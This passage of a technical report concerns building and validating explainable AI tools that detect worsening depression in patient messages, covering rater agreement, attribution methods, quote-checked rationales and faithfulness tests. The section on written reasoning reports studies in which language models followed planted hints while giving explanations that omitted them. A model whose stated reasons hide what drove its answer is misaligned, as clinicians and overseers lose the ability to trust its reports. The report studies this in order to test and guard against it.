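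The project then revised its scoring guide and held calibration sessions, in which clinicians practise and compare their ratings. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes the form that clinicians used in a later validation study. The form has 30 defined items and a separate rating of the user's suicide risk as none, low, high or imminent, with a definition for each level. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), calibrated clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The two results show that the early disagreement could be reduced, but not how much of the improvement came from training, because they use different measures and different versions of the guide.

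What clinicians are asked to rate can also affect how well they agree. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three licensed clinicians judged chatbot replies in simulated crises. Their kappa was 0.64 when they checked the final reply against specific criteria, such as whether it named a crisis line, but about 0.03 when they rated 492 individual replies from these conversations for safety on a three-point scale. The researchers withdrew the ratings of individual replies and made no claims from them. If nearly all the replies looked safe, the rarity of unsafe ones may explain part of the drop. But a clinic that plans to label thousands of single messages as "safe" or "concerning" is giving its raters a similar task, and should check their agreement on a small batch first.

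Rein and colleagues also looked for the cause of a milder disagreement. Clinicians agreed only 75% of the time on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. Subtle distress did not explain this, because agreement was slightly lower when users stated their distress openly (74%) than when they implied it (79%). Agreement was also no higher for criteria that quoted the user's exact words. The remaining explanation was that the instructions did not say whether a reply must name the distress or could just act on it. The clinic's raters would face a similar problem with "worsening". One might require the patient to report feeling worse, while another might accept a cancelled visit to his sister as evidence.

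### The ceiling on measurable accuracy

Disagreement among raters limits how accurate any tool can appear. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from random error. Error in the tool or in the standard weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the tool × reliability of the standard)

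Suppose the true correlation between what the tool measures and the severity of depression is 0.80. If the tool has a reliability of 0.90 and a single clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the observed correlation will be 0.80 × √0.54, or about 0.59. A flawless tool would correlate at only √0.60, or about 0.77, with that clinician's ratings. Averaging the ratings of three equally reliable clinicians raises the reliability of the ratings to 0.82 and the maximum correlation to 0.90.

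For the same reason, a model that agrees with a panel's consensus more often than the panel's members agree with one another, as happened in K-Bench, is not necessarily a better judge than they are. The consensus leaves out some of the individual errors that make two clinicians disagree.

Errors in yes-or-no labels can distort the results even more. In a set of 1,000 messages with 100 true cases, a standard might correctly label 90 of the cases but also mislabel 90 of the other 900 messages as cases, for a total of 180. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 100 true cases. Only 90 of those are among the standard's 180, so the tool's sensitivity would appear to be 90 / 180, or 50%.

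The formula for correlations assumes that the errors are random and unrelated, so the ceiling does not hold if the tool and the standard make the same mistakes. A model trained on one clinician's labels learns that clinician's habits along with the symptoms, and both will raise its score when it is tested against the same clinician's labels. The test labels should come from different clinicians or from a different method.

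### When psychiatrists side with the model

Questionnaire scores can be wrong too. For *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected spoken accounts of one happy and one painful memory from 3,699 people in South Korea. They trained language models on most of the transcripts to predict the speakers' PHQ-9 scores. The best model distinguished scores of 5 or more from lower ones with an AUC of 0.79.

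The researchers then picked out 16 cases in which the PHQ-9 contradicted a highly confident answer from a version of the model that also gave explanations. Two psychiatrists reviewed the cases independently. Both agreed with the model's answer in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four. In ten of the 12, the model and the psychiatrists identified depression in someone who had scored below 5. The psychiatrists suggested that some of these people experienced distress as physical symptoms or had little awareness of their own moods.

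This is good evidence that the model interpreted those transcripts much as a psychiatrist would, but much weaker evidence that the questionnaire was wrong about the people. The psychiatrists worked from the participants' narratives without interviewing anyone themselves. The memories could be decades old, whereas the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks. The psychiatrists noted several times that the person's current mood was unclear and that the model had put too much weight on past events. One participant had spoken about a son who had died, which would produce sorrowful language whether or not the speaker was depressed.

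The selection of cases also favoured the model. The psychiatrists reviewed only its confident disagreements with the PHQ-9, so nobody knows how often they would have rejected an answer on which the model and the questionnaire agreed. They also commented on the model's reasoning, and if they read its explanation before judging a case, it may have influenced them.

The four cases on which the two psychiatrists disagreed show that a transcript can be interpreted in different ways. In one, the participant was reluctant to share feelings and dealt with stress alone. One psychiatrist took this for a healthy personal style, and the other for the loneliness of mild depression. Settling such cases would require an interview by someone who had seen neither the model's answer nor the questionnaire. In a clinic, the psychologist could ask the patient about any conflict between their messages and their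 PHQ-9 score.

### A labelling procedure

A clinic that needs ratings of its own messages can start from Byun and colleagues' work on CRADLE Bench and improve on it in several places. Their four annotators were two licensed psychologists, a postdoctoral resident in clinical psychology and a clinical social worker. They labelled Reddit posts for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse.

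The work began with three rounds of training. In each, two annotators labelled 60 posts separately, compared their answers, discussed the disagreements with other experts and revised the guide. The team changed categories as well as definitions, adding child abuse after the first round and, in the third, separating past from ongoing crises and passive from active suicidal thoughts. A wish to be dead counts as passive, and thoughts involving a method, an intention or preparation count as active. Agreement (kappa) on suicidal thoughts rose from 0.64 in the first round to 0.81 in the second, but agreement on domestic violence fell from 0.76 to 0.52.

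After the third round, only one annotator labelled each post. This saved money but left no measure of how reliable most of the 600 test labels were. Kappa for ongoing domestic violence had been only 0.41 in the last round with two annotators. A clinic can use single labels for its training data, where a model can tolerate some noise. At least two clinicians, and preferably three, should rate every message in the smaller set used to decide whether the tool is fit for use, without seeing one another's answers or the tool's output.

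Raters also need a "not enough information" option. Annotators following the CRADLE Bench guide were to leave a post unlabelled if they were unsure. Since every post in the finished test set has at least one label, unclear posts probably ended up as "no crisis", like posts in which nothing was wrong. A model trained on such data learns to treat unclear posts as safe. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, raters could mark a symptom as "not assessable", which separated unclear cases from those in which the symptom was absent. The clinic's tool needs the same distinction in its training data to learn when to output "no estimate".

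The next step is adjudication, in which a senior clinician reviews disputed items and decides on a final label. In CRADLE Bench, a board-certified psychologist reviewed 131 of the 600 test posts. The researchers had selected these because the human label differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models, and they later tested models from both families on the same posts. This kind of check can catch an annotator's careless mistake, but it misses mistakes that humans and models share. Its corrections can also move the labels closer to the models' answers but never further from them. A fairer method is to send the adjudicator every item on which the human raters disagreed, plus a random sample of those on which they agreed, and to hide the models' answers.

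A dataset should keep the original ratings alongside the final label. The clinicians in Rein and colleagues' study were unanimous on 75% of 2,908 judgements, and the researchers are releasing each clinician's label along with the majority verdict. With the individual ratings, a developer can report accuracy separately for clear and disputed messages. If two of three clinicians flagged a message, a predicted probability of 0.65 may be a fair summary of their opinion, but it would be scored as partly wrong if the dataset stored only "flagged".

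The invented clinic needs more than ratings of messages as its standard, because its tool estimates whether the patient has got worse. The patient could complete a PHQ-9 before each weekly session, and the clinic could define worsening in advance as a rise of at least five points, a common threshold for a meaningful change. The clinic would then use clinicians' ratings to check whether the phrases the tool highlights express symptoms. An interviewer who has not seen the tool's output could also assess a random sample of patients, along with some whose messages and questionnaire scores suggest opposite changes.

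## Building a model that can give its reasons

The kind of reason a psychologist can get from the tool depends on the choice of model. A linear model can show how it calculated its output, while a neural network needs a separate procedure to estimate how much each word contributed. A symptom-level model shows the sentences behind each symptom score, and a generative model writes its reasons in prose. Each design can process the message that reached the invented clinic at two in the morning: "Still not sleeping. I cancelled on my sister again and I don't see the point of Thursday's session."

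### A linear model

The logistic regression in the background section gave this message a probability of 0.33. Its weights are easier to read with the equation rearranged:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, b is the constant, and each x is a feature with its own weight w. Adding one unit of a feature multiplies the odds by e^w, whatever else the message contains. The hopelessness phrase, with a weight of 1.5, multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and each pronoun, with a weight of 0.1, multiplies them by about 1.1. The effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. The phrase raises this message's probability from 0.10 to 0.33, but it would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.82.

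Weights are comparable only if the features share a scale. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so each weight is the change in log-odds when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The model sorts Reddit posts into "anxiety" and "control" using 13 features, of which six measure sentiment, two measure first-person singular pronouns and five measure structure, such as length and punctuation. The rate of first-person pronouns has the largest weight, +4.11. In the model, a post one standard deviation above the average rate therefore has about 61 times the odds of being an "anxiety" post as an otherwise identical post at the average rate. On authors not in the training data, the model was 90% accurate, with an AUC of 0.95.

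These figures look much weaker given how the posts were labelled. Posts counted as "anxiety" if they came from forums such as r/Anxiety and r/HealthAnxiety, and as controls if they came from general forums such as r/AskReddit. People post on anxiety forums to describe their own troubles and on r/AskReddit to ask strangers questions, so pronouns would help to separate the two kinds of post even if none of the writers had an anxiety disorder. With only the two pronoun features, the model reached an F1 of 87%, compared with 89% with all 13 features. Utsa also hid words such as "anxiety" and "panic" from the model, which had little effect on its performance, but a large change was unlikely because none of the 13 features counts such words directly.

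The study's clinical check is weaker than its summary suggests. The summary mentions people with diagnosed anxiety disorders, but the check used interviews with 35 people grouped by their scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. Utsa compared the features in the two groups but did not report the classifier's accuracy on the interviews. Nine of 12 features differed in the same direction as on Reddit. Only three, not including the pronoun rate, differed significantly in both datasets.

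Three of the 18 words in the clinic's message are first-person pronouns. "I moved my appointment so I can collect my daughter" has four in ten words, so its pronoun rate would count more heavily towards anxiety, even though it only describes a change of plans. The main advantage of a linear model is that a psychologist who can see the weights can spot this mistake. Some weights are still hard to interpret separately. Utsa's sentiment software divides each post into negative, neutral and positive shares that add up to one, so the neutral share cannot rise unless at least one of the others falls.

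Simpler models are less accurate. In *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* (Islam, Haque and colleagues, 2026), the best linear model based on word frequencies reached an average F1 of 63.5% across eight depression-related emotions, compared with 77.4% for a combination of four neural networks. For four severity levels, the figures were 62.7% and 79.6%.

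### A neural network with attributions

Islam and colleagues' system averages the probabilities from four networks, giving more weight to those that did better in validation. Its output can't be read directly as a simple sum of input contributions, so an attribution method changes the input and records how the output changes.

The best-known approach borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payout is the model's output. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are known, and n is the number of features, the share of feature i is:

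φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The right-hand bracket is the change when the feature joins the set, and the left-hand bracket weights that change so that every order of adding the features counts equally. Suppose a neural network gives the following probabilities for the message, depending on which of its three statements it receives:

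| Statements included | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Sleep | 0.09 |
| Sister | 0.09 |
| Session | 0.18 |
| Sleep and sister | 0.15 |
| Sleep and session | 0.24 |
| Sister and session | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.42 |

The remark about the session adds 0.12 if it comes first, 0.15 after sleep, 0.21 after the sister and 0.27 if it comes last. Its Shapley value is 0.12/3 + 0.15/6 + 0.21/6 + 0.27/3 = 0.19. The sister gets 0.10 and sleep gets 0.07. The three values add up to the whole rise of 0.36, from 0.06 to 0.42.

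In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used set of methods for estimating these values. They proved that, for a given definition of v, only the Shapley division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The number of network runs needed for an exact calculation doubles with each extra feature. Treating each of the message's 18 words as a feature would take 262,144 runs, so the software uses a sample of the word combinations.

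For a linear model with independent features, the formula becomes much simpler. Learning the value of feature i changes the expected output by the same amount whichever features are already known, so the average over all orders is just that amount:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If one message in ten contains a hopelessness phrase, a message that has one gets a contribution of 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.35 to its log-odds. A message without one gets 1.5 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.15, because the phrase's absence is slightly reassuring.

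Words in real messages are not independent, so the credit each phrase gets depends on what "not known" means. Suppose a linear model gives the hopelessness phrase a weight of 1.5 and the sleep phrase a weight of 0, and the two always appeared together in past messages, in 20% of them. The software can fill in an unknown phrase at random from past messages, which gives hopelessness 1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2 and sleep 0. Or it can infer the unknown phrase from the known one. Because each phrase reveals the other, each then gets 0.6. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these two definitions agree only when the features are independent. The random method describes the model's arithmetic, but it tests a neural network on combinations that nobody writes. Inferring the phrase stays closer to real messages, but it can credit a phrase that the model ignores.

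Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) makes many copies of the message with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's weights become the explanation. Deleting "don't" from "don't see the point of Thursday's session" reverses the meaning, as does deleting "not" from "still not sleeping". LIME may therefore highlight "don't" and "not", which give the psychologist little information. If the man had also written "insomnia", LIME would split the weight between the two mentions of his sleep problem, and each would look less important.

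Even a correctly calculated share can hide how a model combines its evidence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model that multiplies independent features centred on zero, where every feature gets an equal share of the output whatever its value. In the table above, the session's 0.19 does not show that the remark matters more than twice as much alongside the other two statements as on its own.

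Islam and colleagues used LIME to highlight the words behind each classification. When they ran it repeatedly on the same text, the overlap between the lists of the ten most important words corresponded to about eight shared words. The explanations were weakest for figurative or indirect language, such as "nothing makes sense". The man's remark about Thursday is of this kind. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Developers need separate tests to check whether highlighted words drive a model's output, but they should at least record the attribution method and how it defines a missing word.

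### Symptom scores with the sentences behind them

A psychologist usually reasons from symptoms rather than from single words to a probability. The DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, lists nine symptoms of a depressive episode and requires at least five for a diagnosis, including low mood or loss of interest. The PHQ-9 questionnaire covers the same nine. A model that reports each symptom separately lets the psychologist accept the evidence for poor sleep, reject the evidence for hopelessness and ask about the rest.

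Manduru and Domeniconi (2026), in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, built such a model for the 21 items of the BDI-II. A language model reads each post and copies the shortest first-person passage that expresses a symptom. A program discards passages that do not occur in the post or in which the language model has low confidence. Another step selects a few representative passages. The language model then classifies evidence about the writer as present, uncertain or absent. It scores the item 0 if the evidence is absent and otherwise gives it a score from 0 to 3. If it found no passage for an item, that item stays blank.

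The selection step matters because people repeat themselves. The number of passages about a symptom barely correlated with how severe the person said it was (0.02 to 0.03), but when the language model received every passage, its scores rose with the number of passages (correlations of about 0.5). Cutting the passages from an average of seven or eight to about two increased exact agreement with the questionnaire by 2 to 7 percentage points.

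In the clinic's message, "Still not sleeping" supports the PHQ-9's sleep item. Cancelling on his sister might indicate loss of interest, and the remark about Thursday might indicate hopelessness. The message does not mention the other six symptoms, which include tiredness and thoughts of death. The PHQ-9 scores how often each problem occurred over two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and the reader cannot tell from "still" how many nights he slept badly. From this message alone, the sleep item could score from 1 to 3 and each of the other eight from 0 to 3, so the total could be anywhere from 1 to 27.

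A longer posting history reduces the problem but does not remove it. Manduru and Domeniconi used the eRisk collections of Reddit posts by people who had completed the BDI-II. In the 2021 collection, people had written about 390 posts each, yet the model found no passage for 36% of the items. When the researchers filled these gaps with zeros, the model placed only 20% of people in the right severity category. A simpler method that always retrieved the closest posts for each item placed 56% correctly. Symptoms of depression tend to occur together, so posts about one may help to estimate another, whereas filling a gap with a zero assumes that the person does not have the symptom.

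Even where the model had found a passage, it chose the exact score for only 34 to 36% of items, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, and its average error was about 0.9 of a point. Some errors came from attributing other people's experiences to the writer. The model listed "they get really violent" as the writer's own agitation, although the post described children at the writer's workplace. Everyday text is also a difficult source in general. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* describes earlier studies that found correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39 between PHQ scores and estimates from Facebook posts or text messages.

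Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, use more of the person's history to fill the gaps. Their system first writes a profile of the person from all their posts. It then retrieves 25 posts for each BDI-II item and separates direct statements from indirect evidence, such as a change in behaviour. In the 2020 eRisk collection, it placed 40% of people in the right severity category, compared with 29% without the profile. However, the profile makes the reasons harder to check, because the score for an item may rest on a general impression of the person instead of a sentence. The researchers also warn that the system may underestimate severe depression.

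Adding up symptoms creates a similar problem. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Chen (2026) had three language models mark the nine PHQ-9 symptoms in single Reddit posts and labelled a post severe if it showed at least five. That threshold assumes that somebody has asked about all nine symptoms. In posts from mental health forums, the two larger models found an average of 2.3 symptoms, and the rule missed 42 of the 50 posts that annotators had labelled severe. When the same models reasoned in writing and chose the label themselves, they missed 16 and 19 of those posts, but rated more than half of all posts too high.

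### A written rationale with checked quotations

A generative model can explain a message in the style of a colleague's handover note: "Reports continuing insomnia. Has cancelled on his sister again. May doubt that therapy is worthwhile." Such a note takes seconds to read, but it can include claims the patient never made. The usual safeguard is to require the model to support every claim with a quotation from the message.

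For the clinic, the instruction could ask the model to list each symptom that the patient reports about himself and mark it present, absent or unclear. For each one marked present or absent, the model must copy the exact words and give the message's number. The instruction should also say that an empty list is an acceptable answer. A short program can then check the result:

1. Find the message with that number and confirm that the patient wrote it. An email may include the clinic's earlier reply underneath.
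2. Ignore differences in capital letters, spacing and the style of quotation marks, then search for the quoted words.
3. Delete the claim if the words are not there.
4. Extend the quotation to the full sentence before displaying it.

The last step is necessary because "see the point of Thursday's session" occurs word for word in a message that means the opposite.

In Chen's study, 98 to 100% of the two larger models' quotations appeared word for word in the post. For the smallest model, the figure was 92% on one set of posts and 81% on the other. Marking symptoms with quotations also gave more repeatable results than free reasoning. When Chen ran the two larger models a second time on the same 706 posts, 21 and 29 severity labels changed if they were based on a count of marked symptoms, compared with 105 and 132 if they were based on free reasoning.

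A real quotation may still fail to support the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 language models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and required a quotation for each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37%, according to another language model that was given only the question, the claim and the quotations. That figure was 76% for GPT-5.4 and 13% for the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini. In most failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, "still not sleeping" would not fully support "insomnia and social withdrawal".

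When the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85%. The guidelines therefore supported most of the claims, but the model had quoted too little of the text. Although patients write less precisely than guidelines are written, the clinic should still limit each claim to one symptom and let the model quote several passages.

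When Chen's models did not find a symptom, they nearly always marked it "unclear", and they marked symptoms "absent" in fewer than 1% of judgements. That seems right, because people seldom mention in their posts the symptoms they don't have. The clinic's program should likewise leave a symptom unscored if nothing passes the quotation check.

Generative models distinguish broad categories better than degrees of severity. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (Kim, Imieye and Yin, 2025) found that GPT-5.5 separated depressed from non-depressed posts with roughly 97% accuracy. But the non-depressed examples came from two forums on unrelated subjects, so GPT-5.5 could have classified many posts correctly by subject alone. When severity was graded on four levels, the best method was 58% accurate, well ahead of asking GPT-5.5 for the level directly.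 In that method, GPT-5.5 described the writer's mental state in one or two sentences, and a logistic regression classified an embedding of the description. A clinician could read the descriptions, but the researchers had told GPT-5.5 not to quote the post, so a program could not check them.

### Computing cost and privacy

| Design | Computing | Where the patient's words go |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Utsa processed 287,000 posts and trained the model in about four hours on a desktop computer without a graphics card | They stay on the clinic's computer |
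| Neural network with attributions | Islam and colleagues' networks needed about 50 milliseconds per text and 7 to 8 GB of graphics memory. Running 1,000 altered copies for LIME one after another would take another 50 seconds | They can stay on a clinic server with a graphics card |
| Symptom scores | One run of a language model per message, then up to two more for each symptom with evidence. Xu and colleagues' profiles also require a pass through the whole history | Manduru and Domeniconi used a model that a clinic with suitable hardware can run itself |
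| Written rationale | One run per message. Chen's models wrote 150 to 250 tokens (word fragments) for a checklist with quotations, and 360 to 610 for free reasoning | To an outside company for most of the strongest models, though smaller ones can run locally |

Local models lose some quality, and the amount depends on the task. Xu and colleagues ran two small models on a single graphics card. In the 2021 eRisk collection, the two models placed 44% and 45% of people in the right severity category, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both hosted by their owners. Chen's small local model did much worse at judging severity. After reasoning about 706 posts from mental health forums, it labelled 526 "severe", while annotators gave that label to only 50. A clinic that wants to keep messages on its own server therefore has to test the exact model it plans to run. If the system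 writes profiles, the clinic must protect them as carefully as the messages, because they contain inferences that the patient never wrote down.

The clinic can also combine designs, so that a language model finds symptoms and quotes the evidence, a program checks the quotations, and a logistic regression with one weight per symptom calculates the probability. The weights would show how the symptoms led to the score, and the psychologist could use the quotations to check the symptoms. Chen tried something similar on a second set of posts. A statistical model trained to give more weight to the rarer severity levels missed 14 to 26 of 56 severe posts, while a simple count missed 43 to 49. However, the model's overall agreement with the labels was lower. None of the posts came from forums about depression, so the clinic would have to fit and test the weights on its own patients.

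### What the clinician's screen should show

The psychologist needs to see the estimate in words at the top of the screen, such as "33% chance that symptoms have worsened since last Thursday's session, based on two messages." The clinic should show a percentage only after checking its calibration, and until then the screen can show "review" or "no estimate". The evidence appears below the estimate. In this example, the man also wrote on Sunday.

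| Symptom | Quoted text | Date | Uncertainty | Evidence against | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | "Still not sleeping." | Tuesday, 02:04 | Clear statement about himself | None found | How many nights, and whether it is worse than last week |
| Loss of interest | "I cancelled on my sister again and I don't see the point of Thursday's session." | Tuesday, 02:04 | Unclear: he gives no reason for cancelling | "Good run with Tom this morning." (Sunday, 11:20) | Why he cancelled, and when |
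| Low mood or hopelessness | "I cancelled on my sister again and I don't see the point of Thursday's session." | Tuesday, 02:04 | Unclear: may be a complaint about the session | None found | What he meant |
| Suicidal thoughts | Not mentioned | – | No estimate | None found | Ask |
| Tiredness, appetite, self-worth, concentration, restlessness or slowing | Not mentioned | – | No estimate | None found | Ask if relevant |

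If no message mentions a symptom, the system must never treat it as absent or zero, either on the screen or in the calculation. Suicidal thoughts keep their own row even when no message refers to them, because a psychologist could wrongly find a missing row reassuring. Each quotation links to the full message so that the psychologist can read what came before and after. The date beside the quotation shows when the patient wrote it. If the patient describes an earlier event, the screen also shows the date of that event or marks it as unknown.

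The model needs a separate instruction to look for evidence against a symptom, such as the run with Tom, because a model that looks only for symptoms will miss it. The same quotation check applies to this evidence. A good morning on Sunday doesn't cancel a bad night on Tuesday, so the screen shows both for the psychologist to weigh. Highlighting individual words is optional. If the clinic includes it, the label should read "words that changed the score", because a highlighted word such as "don't" is not itself a symptom.

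## Testing whether the explanations are true and useful

The invented clinic's screen shows a probability, with quotations and perhaps highlighted words as reasons. These reasons need separate tests for faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. They are faithful if they identify what drove the output, and plausible if psychologists find them convincing, a distinction Jacovi and Goldberg set out for language software in 2020. They are useful if psychologists make better decisions with them than without them.

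### Deletion tests for faithfulness

If a phrase drove the output, removing it should change the output. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues published in 2020, turned this idea into two measures:

comprehensiveness = p(whole message) − p(message without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(whole message) − p(highlighted words alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model needed the highlighted words. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because it needed little else.

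The neural network in the previous section gave the man's message a probability of 0.42. Its outputs for parts of the message supply the rest of the calculation:

| Highlighted | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Sister | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Sleep | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
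| Sister and session | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The remark about the session is the best single highlight. Highlighting only the remark about sleep would explain this output badly, even though poor sleep is a textbook symptom of depression. A highlight chosen at random from the three statements would have an average comprehensiveness of 0.19, so an attribution method has to score higher than that to be useful. Longer highlights usually score better simply because the test removes more text, so the random highlights must be the same length as the method's.

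Islam and colleagues ran a deletion test on their depression classifiers. The measured drop in probability was 0.13 when they masked the five words that LIME ranked highest and 0.25 when they masked the top ten. Deleting the ten words gave 0.28, and replacing them with an "unknown" marker gave 0.23, so developers need to report how they remove words. The published summary of these tests gives no figure for removing ten random words, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to LIME's choice of words.

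Deletion tests can also understate or overstate a phrase's importance. If a message mentions the same symptom twice, deleting one mention may barely change the model's output because the other remains. LIME has the same problem, so developers should remove all mentions together. Deletion can overstate importance if the model reacts to the unnatural text left behind. Developers can check for this by replacing the phrase with a neutral sentence of similar length.

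An explanation that a psychologist would find unconvincing can still be useful to a developer if it faithfully shows a flaw in the model. In *MentalRoBERTa-Caps*, a study of mental health posts, LIME traced some misclassifications to irrelevant words such as "Disneyland".

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights need testing before they are used as explanations. Many neural networks calculate these weights to set how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing, and researchers displayed them as explanations that seemed to need no testing. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction.

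Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping them afterwards for a single message proves little. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. When they trained whole networks to use different weights, the new weights were less useful to a simple model than the originals, which suggests that the originals carried some information about the task. Neither paper gives a clinic grounds to accept attention weights as explanations without testing them, so a supplier who presents them that way should also provide deletion results.

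### Whether written reasoning reports the real cause

Written reasons are harder to test because they can leave out a cause. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a model's reasoning. The reasoning should determine the answer, it should capture everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it should change the answer. A model fails these conditions if it gets the answer directly from the prompt and writes reasoning that has no effect on it.

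To test whether a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint. In the version that *CRoS* (2026) describes, they take questions the model answers correctly, add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 100 medical exam questions. When the prompt ended with a wrong hint, the models chose the hinted option 74 to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases, but followed it about as often as the others. The medical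 reasons the models gave for the hinted answer were not why they chose it, although obeying a line like "the correct answer is option B" is partly just following instructions.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When the hint came from a "professor" and the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question, one small model acknowledged it at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped when the hint was a visual pattern or was in the metadata. The objection is a fair point about definitions, but a psychologist reads only one explanation, and an incomplete one can leave out the cause that matters.

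Other researchers test explanations by deleting the evidence that a model cites. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support up to five reasoning steps with quotations from the question, then removed the quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly small models with 150 exam questions. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23% of the time, and 19% of the time when the concept was a symptom, the type of evidence a psychologist would most often see.

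These percentages probably understate how much the evidence mattered. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may lower the model's confidence without changing its answer. That could also explain why cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). A model that gives two answers nearly equal probability will also sometimes switch by chance after a deletion that had no effect. In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, one of the "causal" concepts is the model's own diagnosis, which does not appear in the case as printed. A clinic should therefore measure changes in probability, and run the unaltered message several times to see how much the output varies.

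Reading the reasoning carefully can't replace these tests. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's solution to a maths problem mattered by restarting the model many times from just before and just after the step. Two steps in which a model checked itself for errors read alike, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable, so a clinic can't test its explanations by having a second model read them.

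The clinic can run its own hint test by adding a line such as "the receptionist thinks this patient is getting worse" to 100 archived messages and selecting the ones whose probability then crosses the alert threshold. If the written reasons for these messages cite poor sleep and never mention the receptionist, they omit the cause. Calculating the probability from separate symptom marks, as the previous section suggested, reduces this problem because the marks determine the score. The clinic still has to check that the quoted words led the language model to mark the symptom.

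### Plausibility, and how a false explanation passes

The simplest way to test plausibility is to have clinicians rate explanations, for example from 1 to 5 on whether the quoted words support the stated symptom and whether the explanation omits anything important. Raters should not know which method produced which explanation, and they should be clinicians rather than laypeople. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the same answers from three chatbot models to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well.

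A second test compares the tool's highlights with words that clinicians marked. Suppose clinicians mark "Still not sleeping" and "don't see the point", seven words in all. The tool highlights "not sleeping" and "don't see the point of Thursday's session", nine words in all, six of which the clinicians also marked. Precision is 6/9, recall is 6/7, and F1, which combines the two, is 0.75.

A tool could score a perfect 1.0 for overlap with clinicians' highlights even if its explanations were entirely false. For example, a model might learn to rely only on the time of day, because patients in its training data who wrote at night were often getting worse. The developer then adds a second model, trained to copy clinicians' highlights. For the message sent at two in the morning, the second model marks exactly the seven words that the clinicians marked, and every psychologist approves. Only the deletion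 test reveals the problem, because deleting those words leaves the probability unchanged. Changing the time to two in the afternoon removes the alert. High overlap is good evidence that people will accept an explanation, so a false explanation with high overlap is more dangerous.

### What clinicians do with advice and explanations

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, so an experiment can detect it only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so they could have been right every time by always agreeing.

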